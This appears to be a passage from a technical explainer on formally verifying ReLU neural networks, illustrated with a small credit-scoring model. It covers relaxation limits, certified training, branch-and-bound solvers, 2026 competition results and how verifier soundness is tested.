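For an unstable neuron, the upper line and the two lower lines with slopes 0 and 1 enclose a triangle. This is the tightest convex shape (one without dents or holes) that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. A verifier could use the whole triangle for every neuron and find the best limit by linear programming. For the bank's property, that limit would still be 0.0, because the upper line is one side of the triangle.

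Salman and colleagues tested how much is lost this way in real networks. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best limits possible with triangles for networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. These limits were only slightly better than those from a faster existing method. An attack that searches for the smallest change that alters a network's answer gave upper estimates of its size that were 1.5 to 5 times the proven lower limits. Salman and colleagues also proved that several methods that work with a dual form of the problem, and so look different, can't do better than the triangle. They called this the convex relaxation barrier.

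The triangle is tightest only for a neuron whose input is a single number z. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, go back one step and relate the neuron's output to the separate numbers that make up z. In the example, debt is at most 0.4, so x1 + x2 − 1 is at most x1 − 0.6. Income is at least 0.6, so x1 − 0.6 is never negative. Therefore

max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) ≤ x1 − 0.6.

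With this limit, the income term cancels completely. The score is at least (x1 − x2) − (x1 − 0.6) = 0.6 − x2, which is at least 0.2, so the verdict is "verified". A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show how to find the most useful one in time proportional to the number of inputs. Their fast algorithm verified more images than any method restricted to triangles could.

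Another way past the barrier is to relax several neurons together. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) illustrates this with a network that computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 as x2 + max(0, x1 − x2). The true maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. Relaxing the ReLU together with the neuron carrying x2 gives exactly 1, because the relaxation can then include the constraint that max(0, x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2.

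*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) examines which functions have at least one ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. Under the triangle relaxation, every convex piecewise linear function of one input has such a network. With two inputs, even a function as simple as their maximum has none.

Multi-neuron relaxations are also limited. Mao and colleagues proved that even the best relaxation that handles all the neurons of a layer jointly is incomplete, and that its error can be arbitrarily large. In their example, the first layers of a network can produce the points (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not the point (1, 1) halfway between them. Any convex shape that contains the first two points must also contain the third. The later layers compute the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances to (1, 1). The true minimum of this sum is 1, but because the relaxation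 includes (1, 1), its lower bound is at most 0.

Relaxing several layers at once doesn't remove the problem. For any fixed share of the layers short of all of them, the relaxation fails on some network, because adding layers that do nothing can push the important ones too far apart to be relaxed together. The researchers checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean. They also showed that every continuous piecewise linear function has some network that the best layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Their construction uses the exact limits, so it can't help anyone find them. In practice, a verifier that must always reach an answer has to combine relaxation with splitting into cases, which the next section covers.

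### Training networks that are easy to bound

Instead of improving the verifier, a developer can train the network so that simple bounds suffice. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on each training example. Certified training computes the loss from a bound on the worst case:

1. Take a training example and the set of all inputs within ε of it.
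2. Propagate intervals to find the lowest margin by which the right answer could beat each wrong one.
3. Compute the loss as if the network had produced these margins.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss.

The result is an upper limit on the true worst-case loss. Adversarial training estimates the same quantity from below by running an attack to find a bad input near the example, then trains on that input. The attack may miss the worst input, so adversarial training does not prove an upper limit on the loss.

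The credit model shows how certified training can cost accuracy. Suppose the applicant with income 0.8 and debt 0.2 repaid their loan, and the bank trains with ε = 0.2. To keep the arithmetic short, let training change only w, the weight on the second neuron, in

s = max(0, x1 − x2) − w·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1).

The interval limit is 0.2 − 0.4w, so training has to lower w from 1 to 0.25 before the limit reaches 0.1. The property already held at w = 1, so this change serves only to make a crude proof succeed. It also affects other applicants. Someone with income 0.9 and debt 0.6 used to score −0.2 and now scores 0.175, so the bank approves them. If such applicants tend to default, the new model makes worse lending decisions, even though it is easier to verify.

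With linear bounds, the limit is 0.2 − 0.2w and w only has to fall to 0.5. The applicant with debt 0.6 then scores 0.05, and the bank still declines them. In experiments, training with the loosest method, interval propagation, has usually given the best results, although this example suggests that tighter bounds should produce better networks.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to the relative smoothness and continuity of the interval bound. Training works by small steps, each guided by how the loss would respond to a small change in the weights. Some tighter relaxations make the loss jump. For example, if a rule sets the lower slope to 0 when a neuron's range is mostly negative and to 1 when it is mostly positive, a tiny change in a weight can switch the slope and move the bound abruptly. Training with intervals also produces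 weights for which intervals are fairly accurate. In the credit model, the gap between the interval limit and the true minimum shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1 as w falls to 0.25. According to earlier work cited in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), training with the other relaxations doesn't have this effect.

The best current methods mix the two kinds of training. A typical loss is

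(1 − λ) × (loss on the attacked input) + λ × (loss from the interval bound).

This mixture is no longer an upper limit on the worst case, but the guarantee comes from a complete verifier that checks the finished network. The share λ can be small. Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 on one set of images. As they reduced λ, ordinary accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

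For the attack part of the loss, they have the network imitate a "teacher", an adversarially trained network of the same design. Their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, show what is lost when a network is trained to be provable. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer. A change of 1/255 is one step of brightness.

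| Allowed change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Correct under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | certified | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The zeros for the teachers are rough estimates, based on the verifier failing to prove robustness on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma tested similar teachers on 500 images and certified 1.2% at 2/255 and none at 8/255. These teachers resist attacks better than the certified networks, so they may well be robust on many images, but they lack a structure that lets a verifier prove it.

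For the certified networks, accuracy under attack is close to proven accuracy. At 8/255, fewer than 1% of the images withstand the attack but lack a proof of robustness. Better verifiers could therefore improve that result very little. The remaining problem is the network itself, which misclassifies almost half of the unaltered images.

Progress at 8/255 has been slow. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned older methods with an automatic search over their settings. Plain interval training, which dates from 2018, then reached a certified accuracy of 35.35% and an ordinary accuracy of 50.98%. Melis and colleagues' newer method improves certified accuracy by half a point and ordinary accuracy by under three points. At 2/255 the gains have been larger. The best certified accuracy from plain interval training was 55.99%, about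 nine points below the newest methods.

Published figures are also probably too high. Kaulen and colleagues note that researchers commonly choose their settings using the test images. When they chose settings on separate images at 2/255, every method did worse. Larger problems are harder still. On a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma reached 28.6% ordinary accuracy and 14.1% certified accuracy for changes of 1/255. All these benchmarks consist of images. A credit model with a few dozen inputs might lose much less accuracy, but we can't tell from these experiments.

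### Networks constrained by design

A network's structure can guarantee some properties whatever training does to the weights. The simplest is monotonicity, which here means that more income can't lower the score. ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so the guarantee holds if no route from income to the score includes a negative weight. In the credit model, income also reaches the score through the second neuron, whose output has a weight of −1. That is why the richer of two applicants with debt 0.9 scored lower in the earlier example.

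Monotonicity also makes a network's output easy to bound. If the score never falls with income and never rises with debt, the lowest score in the bank's set belongs to the applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.4. Running the network once on that applicant gives the exact minimum.

But the sign rule excludes some sensible models. At debt 0.2, the credit model's score rises with income until income reaches 0.8, then stays at 0.6. A ReLU network with no negative weights on the paths from income to the score can't level off like this. As income rises, the slope of each neuron's output stays the same or gets steeper, and adding these outputs together can't make the slope flatter. Designers can avoid the problem with activation functions that flatten out, or with layers that take the minimum of several values.

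A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a network's output can change as its inputs change. If no input changes by more than ε, a network with Lipschitz constant K changes its output by at most K·ε. The formulas for the four triangles show that K = 2 for the credit model. The applicant with income 0.8 and debt 0.2 scores 0.6, so anyone whose income and debt are each within 0.2 of that applicant's scores at least 0.6 − 2·0.2 = 0.2, which proves the bank's property.

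But finding K for a large network is difficult. The usual shortcut is to multiply the limits for each layer. In the credit model, each layer can at most double a change, so the shortcut gives K = 4 and a minimum score of −0.2, the same minimum that intervals give. Designers of 1-Lipschitz networks avoid this problem by choosing layers that never enlarge a change, so the product is never more than 1. The verifier then only has to run the network once and compare the margin with ε.

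In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet, a network of this type, outperforms the best ReLU network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its certified accuracy is 40.39%, more than four points higher, and its ordinary accuracy is slightly higher, at 54.84%. At 2/255 it is far behind, with 56.94% certified and 67.72% ordinary accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations for larger changes. For changes measured by straight-line distance, Lipschitz designs compete with randomised smoothing, a statistical method that a later section covers.

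### Spreading the computation over several GPUs

Backward substitution uses large tables of coefficients as well as the network's weights, and standard tools keep all of this in the memory of one graphics processor (GPU). A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons has about a billion weights, which take up 4 gigabytes before bounding starts. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques used to train large models to split the memory load between GPUs, and tested them on two GPUs with 48 gigabytes each.

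Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the coefficients. For a network built around that layer, it cut the peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But in deeper networks, the GPUs would have to communicate constantly to compute good limits for the intermediate neurons, so the implementation uses intervals there. The final limits moved by between 2.5 and 5.6 with four layers of 256 neurons, and by more than 700 with six layers. The six-layer limits are still sound but too loose to prove anything.

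The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the stored weights across GPUs and reassembles each layer just before using it. The resulting bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from one GPU. For a network with four layers of 8,192 neurons, peak memory fell by about a third, from 14.8 to 9.8 gigabytes.

These savings disappeared when the verifier optimised the slopes and split the problem into cases, because it then stores separate slopes for every unsolved case. In a network with only 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes. Dividing the weights between two GPUs saved no memory in that network and added about 4 megabytes. The billion-weight network had a single hidden layer and was used to test memory use, with no property to prove. The largest network for which Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a completed proof, an image classifier from the 2024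 competition, has about 95 megabytes of weights and already fitted on one GPU.

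## Getting an exact answer by splitting into cases

The bank still can't prove that the credit model approves everyone with income between 0.6 and 1 and debt between 0 and 0.4. Linear bounds put the lowest score at 0.0, because a single formula had to cover both of the second neuron's states. A verifier can instead treat the two states separately, as in the first proof about this model. The score is x1 − x2 if the neuron is off and 1 − 2·x2 if it is on. Both formulas have a minimum of 0.2 over the set, which is also the true lowest score, so the verifier returns "verified".

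Most complete verifiers use a general form of this argument called branch and bound:

1. Compute bounds for the whole problem, and stop if they prove the property.
2. Otherwise, pick an unstable neuron and make two smaller problems, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
3. Bound each smaller problem. Close it if the bounds prove the property or show that the case is impossible. Stop with "violated" if an input turns up that breaks the property.
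4. Split whatever is still open, and answer "verified" once nothing is.

A verifier rarely needs to check all 2^n cases, because fixing one neuron as on or off narrows the range of others and often makes them stable, and many combinations can't occur. One example is the property that the model declines everyone with debt of at least 0.8. Both neurons are unstable over that range, but the first can't be on while the second is off, because income would have to be at least as high as debt, so at least 0.8, while the two added up to no more than 1. In the other three cases, the score is never above 0.

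A verifier can also split the inputs. Suppose it cuts the bank's first set at income 0.8 and computes linear bounds for each half. The lower limit is 0.133 for the upper half, which is enough, but 0.067 for the lower half, which isn't. Cutting the lower half again at 0.7 gives limits of 0.12 and 0.14, which completes the proof. Splitting works well with a handful of inputs, but cutting each of the 150,528 inputs of a large image classifier once would make 2^150,528 pieces.

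### SMT solving and Reluplex

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a formula that mixes logic with arithmetic has a solution. It can treat a ReLU as an "or" between two linear cases, but then it may have to try every combination of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts off most of the splitting by extending the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities.

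Reluplex uses separate variables for a neuron's input and its output, and lets them disagree for a while. The credit model can show how this works. The bank's earlier claim that it approves everyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least 0.1 was false, and a search for a counterexample with a score of at most 0.05 might go like this:

1. Start with income 0.5 and debt 0.4. The second neuron's input is −0.1 and its output is 0, so the score is 0.1, which is too high.
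2. Raise the second neuron's output to 0.05. The score is now low enough, but a ReLU with input −0.1 can't have that output.
3. Repair the neuron by raising its input to 0.05 too. Income and debt must now add up to 1.05 and still differ by 0.1, so income is 0.575 and debt is 0.475.
4. All the conditions hold, and this applicant is a counterexample.

The search never split a neuron. Reluplex splits a neuron only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the limits on each neuron, and Katz's team often found that after splits on about 10% of the neurons, all the rest became stable. When a case is contradictory, the solver traces the contradiction to the split that caused it. If that was the fifth of eight nested splits, the solver can undo the last three immediately.

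The team compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on eight simple problems with a limit of four hours each. Two of the SMT solvers solved none and the other two solved two each. Gurobi solved three, each in about a second, but ran out of time whenever it had to split into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them.

### The ACAS Xu networks

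The main test was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the right advice for every situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They trained 45 networks as a possible replacement, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. It takes five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

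Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (a low score means good advice) | 45 | proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | proved for all | 11 hours |
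| If the other aircraft is near and coming from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had already shown up in simulations, and the team said retraining would address it. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the team decided the behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the error was in the specification.

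The 41 proofs in the first row took an average of about 37,000 splits each. That is a tiny fraction of the 10^90 activation patterns that 300 neurons could have, but the proofs still took hours per network. This was a large advance in 2017, since earlier dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20 neurons in a single hidden layer.

The same problems are now easy to solve. The 2026 verification competition included 186 pairs of an ACAS Xu network and a property, each with a limit of 116 seconds. According to Ladner and colleagues, three tools solved all 186, including those on which Reluplex had timed out. The correct answer was "verified" for 139 and "violated" for 47.

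### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming finds the best value of a linear formula under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. To describe an unstable neuron in this form, let z be its input, with limits l < 0 < u, and let y be its output. A new variable δ is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Four constraints are then enough:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·δ
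- y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

If δ is 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal z. If δ is 0, the first and third force y to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. In both cases, y equals max(0, z). Once every unstable neuron has these constraints, a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi can search for the lowest possible score.

The solver starts by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then describe the triangle from the previous section, so the first answer for the bank's property is again 0.0, at income 0.6 and debt 0.4. At that point δ is 0.5, but a neuron must be either on or off. The solver therefore tries δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately and gets 0.2 both times.

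Tighter limits l and u make the triangle smaller and leave fewer neurons to split. For some smaller networks, α,β-CROWN, the verifier whose slope optimisation appeared earlier, first computes tight limits with its own methods and then uses mixed-integer programming.

### Branch and bound on a GPU

Solving a linear program for every case is precise but slow. The best tools in recent competitions instead use linear bounds, which are looser but can be computed for many cases at once on a GPU. The verifier makes more splits this way but spends much less time on each.

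Linear bounds need some help to make use of a split. Consider again the applicants with debt of at least 0.8, in the impossible case where the first neuron is on and the second is off. The score formula for this case is x1 − x2, which reaches 0.2 at income 1 and debt 0.8, too high to prove a refusal. But that applicant's second neuron is on, so they don't belong to the case at all. The method β-CROWN brings in the missing condition with an adjustable weight β:

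x1 − x2 ≤ (x1 − x2) − β(x1 + x2 − 1).

This holds for any β of at least 0, because x1 + x2 − 1 can't be positive while the second neuron is off. With β = 1, the right-hand side is 1 − 2·x2, which is at most −0.6, and this settles the case. The tool improves both β and the slopes α by gradient steps.

Cutting planes tighten the bounds further. A cutting plane is an inequality that holds for every real input but excludes some of the impossible points in a relaxation. The limit max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) ≤ x1 − 0.6 from the previous section is an example. A verifier can also derive cuts from the cases it has closed. When debt is at least 0.8, the first neuron cannot be on while the second is off, so δ1 ≤ δ2 in every remaining case. In a network with thousands of neurons, one such inequality may rule out a huge number of on/off combinations.

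Such an impossible combination is called a conflict, and a later query can sometimes reuse it. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, note that people often ask many similar questions about one network. To find how far an applicant's figures can change before the decision does, for example, a verifier tries one distance after another. They proved that a conflict stays valid whenever the new query covers a subset of what the old one covered. The conflict above still holds for debt of at least 0.9, but not for debt of at least 0.4, because an applicant with income 0.5 and debt 0.4 has that combination. When they added conflict reuse to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, three kinds of task ran up to 1.9 times faster.

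In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team reported a larger gain from a method that discards the parts of a case where the property already holds. The method cut total running time by more than half on controller stability problems, according to Kaulen and colleagues' report on that year's competition.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that if a counterexample exists, there is short evidence for it that a computer can check quickly. It also means that a fast verification method would give fast methods for many other problems that people have failed to solve quickly for decades.

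The first part is simple. The evidence is a list of which neurons are on. Once that list is fixed, everything is linear, and linear programming quickly finds an input if one exists.

For the second part, one shows that a verifier could solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three variables or their negations. The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The following construction turns any such formula into a network:

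1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
2. Give it one neuron for each clause. The neuron subtracts the clause's three terms from 1, with 1 − c standing for "not c", and applies ReLU. For "a or b or not c" this comes to max(0, c − a − b). It is 1 if a and b are false and c is true, which is the only way to break the clause, and 0 for every other choice of true and false.
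3. For each variable x, compute x − max(0, 2x − 1). This equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x after that, so it is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1.
4. Add all these numbers together to get the output.

None of the numbers is ever negative, so the output is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A verifier then tries to prove that the output is always above 0. A counterexample is a solution to the formula, and a proof shows that there is no solution. The network has only one neuron for each clause and two for each variable (one just carries x through), so building it takes very little time.

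The idea comes from Katz and colleagues, but their third step used a different expression, which was meant to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1 but also allows 0.5. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in both halves of the original proof. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value. They noted in an earlier version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), that networks used in practice easily meet such conditions.

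So unless 3-SAT has a fast solution, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network, or even on every shallow one. But the theorem is about the worst case, so the bank can't use it to predict whether its own network will be hard to verify. The hard networks in the proof encode 3-SAT formulas, while a trained network on a small set of inputs may have only a few unstable neurons. Even the networks that encode 3-SAT are manageable when the formulas are small. One competition benchmark consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, written as ReLU networks much like the one above. In 2026 four tools solved all of them, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per formula.

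Some trained networks are also hard to verify in practice. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that had gone through certified training, which was supposed to make them easy to verify. He checked 10,000 robustness properties for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and the tool timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000, or about 5%.

### What the tools can do in 2026

The 2026 competition took place in Lisbon in July. It had 13 ranked tools and 3,373 problems in 24 regular benchmarks, up from seven ranked tools and 16 regular benchmarks the year before. Each benchmark is worth up to 100 points, and the best tool on it gets all 100. These are the top four tools, along with a deliberately simple one that came ninth:

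| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Properties verified | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems. It had also won in 2025, when it solved 2,575 problems and scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2. The two years aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks changed. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, so the selection may suit its tool somewhat, although at least half of the participants had to vote for each benchmark.

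Vibecheck is a new verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It finished less than 3% behind a verifier that several universities have developed for years.

SuperSimple runs an attack and then computes linear bounds with optimised slopes, but it never splits. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The gap in proofs gives a rough idea of how much splitting adds, but it probably exaggerates the effect because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the designers of some benchmarks had removed the problems that simple bounds could solve.

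### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

A network's parameters are its weights and biases, and people often use their number as a measure of how hard a network is to verify. The results of α,β-CROWN in 2026 show how badly this works:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
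| Small Vision Transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The Vision Transformers have about 1,800 times fewer parameters than VGG-16, but the tool still failed on over a third of the problems. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200, but the designers had left out images with known counterexamples, so this benchmark is unlikely to reveal when a tool wrongly reports a proof. The drone controller is tiny, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck could prove any of its properties.

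How hard a network is to verify depends more on the set of inputs than on the network's size. If the bank considers only applicants with income between 0.6 and 0.8 and debt of at most 0.2, both neurons of the credit model are stable and no split is necessary. Both are unstable over the whole input square. Some of the VGG-16 problems change a single pixel, which probably leaves most of the network's neurons stable, while the drone problems cover whole regions of possible states. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but many of these are zero, and with only two inputs a verifier can divide the input square into smaller pieces.

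In a ReLU network, the problem is linear once every neuron is fixed as on or off. A transformer, the design behind language models, also multiplies computed numbers by each other and uses smooth functions such as the exponential. These operations stay nonlinear even when the ReLUs are fixed, so the verifier has to cut their ranges into smaller and smaller pieces. The competition's designers had to shrink its transformers to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and these transformers classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

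Training also affects how often the verifier times out. Kaulen's six classifiers included a standard and a wider version of the same design. When he trained and tested them for changes of 2/255, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.6% of properties for the standard network and 14.3% for the wider one. When he trained and tested them for changes four times larger, 8/255, it timed out on only 1.3% for each. Training for larger changes probably makes a network easier to bound, but it also reduces accuracy, as the previous section described.

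Even two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen developed ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its neurons are unstable. They use it to make old benchmark problems hard again. So the most reliable way for the bank to find out whether it can verify its network is to run a verifier on it.

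### When the network controls something

A proof about ACAS Xu covers one piece of advice, but whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a long series of advice, because each turn changes the network's next input. To verify a closed loop like this, a tool starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's outputs over that set, and uses the equations of motion to find a new set that contains every state the system could reach by the next decision. It repeats this until the end of the period being checked. If a set includes states the system can't actually reach, the error carries over into the next round, so the sets can grow too large to be useful for a proof.

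*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools worked on 12 problems of this kind. In one, a car follows another that suddenly brakes, and the tool has to show that the gap stays safe for five seconds. The network sets the acceleration every 0.1 seconds, so it makes 50 decisions in a row. To keep the sets tight, the tools use curved shapes that record how the control depends on the state. CROWN-Reach, a relative of α,β-CROWN, also splits the set of starting states.

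Another problem involves a system related to ACAS Xu that tells a pilot to climb or descend. It has nine small networks, one for each piece of advice it can give, and every second the latest advice determines which network runs next. The pilot can follow the same advice with different accelerations, so a proof has to cover every acceleration the pilot might choose as well as the networks' advice.

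## Checking whether a verdict of "verified" can be trusted

Suppose an outside supplier sells the bank a credit network with a verifier's report that lists every required property as "verified". The bank could confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once, but it couldn't confirm a "verified" verdict that way. A careful reviewer would therefore test the verifier, compare its arithmetic with the deployed program's, make sure the verified file is the model in use, and ask for a proof that another program can check.

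### Testing the verifier on properties known to be false

In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported a proof for every problem in a benchmark of small Vision Transformers, and no other tool had found a counterexample. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoundnessBench* that nobody knows the right answer to many hard benchmark problems, so a false proof can go unnoticed.

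They built networks with counterexamples they had planted themselves. Most verifiers start with a quick attack that looks for counterexamples. If the attack finds the planted one, the tool answers "violated" and never runs the code that produces proofs. The counterexamples therefore had to be hard to find, and the team hid them in four steps:

1. They generated random inputs. For half of these, they picked a random point near the edge of the allowed region as the future counterexample.
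2. They trained the network to misclassify that point by a very small margin, since a large margin would make it easier for attacks to find.
3. During the same training, they attacked the network and trained it to classify the points that the attacks found correctly. They kept reusing points from the last 300 rounds, because training on new points alone tended to undo earlier progress.
4. They ran much stronger attacks on the finished network and discarded every planted counterexample that these found.

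The other half of the inputs have no planted counterexample, so a developer can't assume that every property is false. The result was 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In one network, where each input number could change by up to 0.5, the planted counterexamples were on average only 0.00026 away from a correctly classified point.

Three well-known tools reported proofs of false properties. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of an image with its average. Both tools compute bounds with the library auto_LiRPA, which assumed that patches sit side by side without overlapping and gave wrong bounds without warning when they didn't. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for 29 of the 30 planted counterexamples in two transformers and one network with a smooth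 activation function. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with the optimiser Gurobi but haven't found the exact cause.

None of the tools gave a false proof on the ordinary ReLU networks, so the bugs were in the less common layers. The reviewer should therefore test the verifier on networks with the same kinds of layers as the bank's own. The shared bug also shows that agreement between two verifiers can be weak evidence. A bank that ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two tools of 2025, might think it had two independent confirmations when both relied on the same faulty library.

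The competition's own error counts depend on what counts as a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 results under two rules. Under the strict rule, a counterexample had to break the property when the organisers ran it again. Under the other rule, it could miss by up to one millionth. These are the wrong or unsupported answers in the regular track:

| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of one millionth |
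|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 495 |

The more lenient rule produced more errors because it accepted more counterexamples, each of which could make another tool's "verified" count as wrong. All 433 additional errors were "verified" verdicts. Most came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and can return "verified" without a proof. Its developer describes those answers as unsound. Without SobolBox, the total is 7 errors under the stricter rule and 58 under the more lenient one.

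Some of the additional errors may have been correct proofs. For example, the credit model's lowest score is exactly 0.2 when income is at least 0.6 and debt is at most 0.4, so a verifier can correctly prove that the score never falls below 0.2 in that range. But with a tolerance of one millionth, the applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.4 would count as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues changed the rule in 2026 for this reason. The input must now satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof.

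The organisers allowed a tolerance because the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer but not on another.

### Comparing the arithmetic

Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Above 2^24, which is 16,777,216, it can represent only every second whole number. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 therefore rounds back to 2^24, and

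2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 0.

In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, the answer is 1. The order of the operations also matters, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 even in single precision. A neuron may add up hundreds of terms, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once.

The credit model shows how rounding can change a decision. In an earlier example, an applicant with a stated income of 0.5 and debt of 0.4 scored exactly 0.1 and got the loan. An ordinary program would decline this applicant because computers can't store 0.4 exactly in binary. In double precision, 0.5 − 0.4 comes out as 0.09999999999999998, just below the cut-off.

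Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations. A careful verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up so that its limits stay valid for the mathematical network, but many tools don't. Jia and Rinard (2020) gave the first systematic warning about this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They ran the complete verifier MIPVerify on image classifiers and compared its verdicts with the results of five implementations of the same layers in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. For some images verified as robust, they found changes within the allowed distance that altered the running network's answer. The rounding errors differed between the five implementations, so checking one doesn't cover the others.

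Szász and colleagues proved for simple sums that even careful rounding in the verifier doesn't close the implementation gap between the mathematical network and the running program. If the program may add the terms in any order, the limits computed in one order can miss a result that another order produces. Networks compute many sums, so they have the same problem, and linear bounds and zonotopes don't avoid it. The researchers tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and none was sound for every environment in which the network might run. Even a verifier that used exact arithmetic would be analysing the mathematical network, not the program. But if the program always uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations, interval limits computed in exactly the same way do cover its results. So the reviewer should ask whether the bank has fixed these settings and whether the verifier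 used them.

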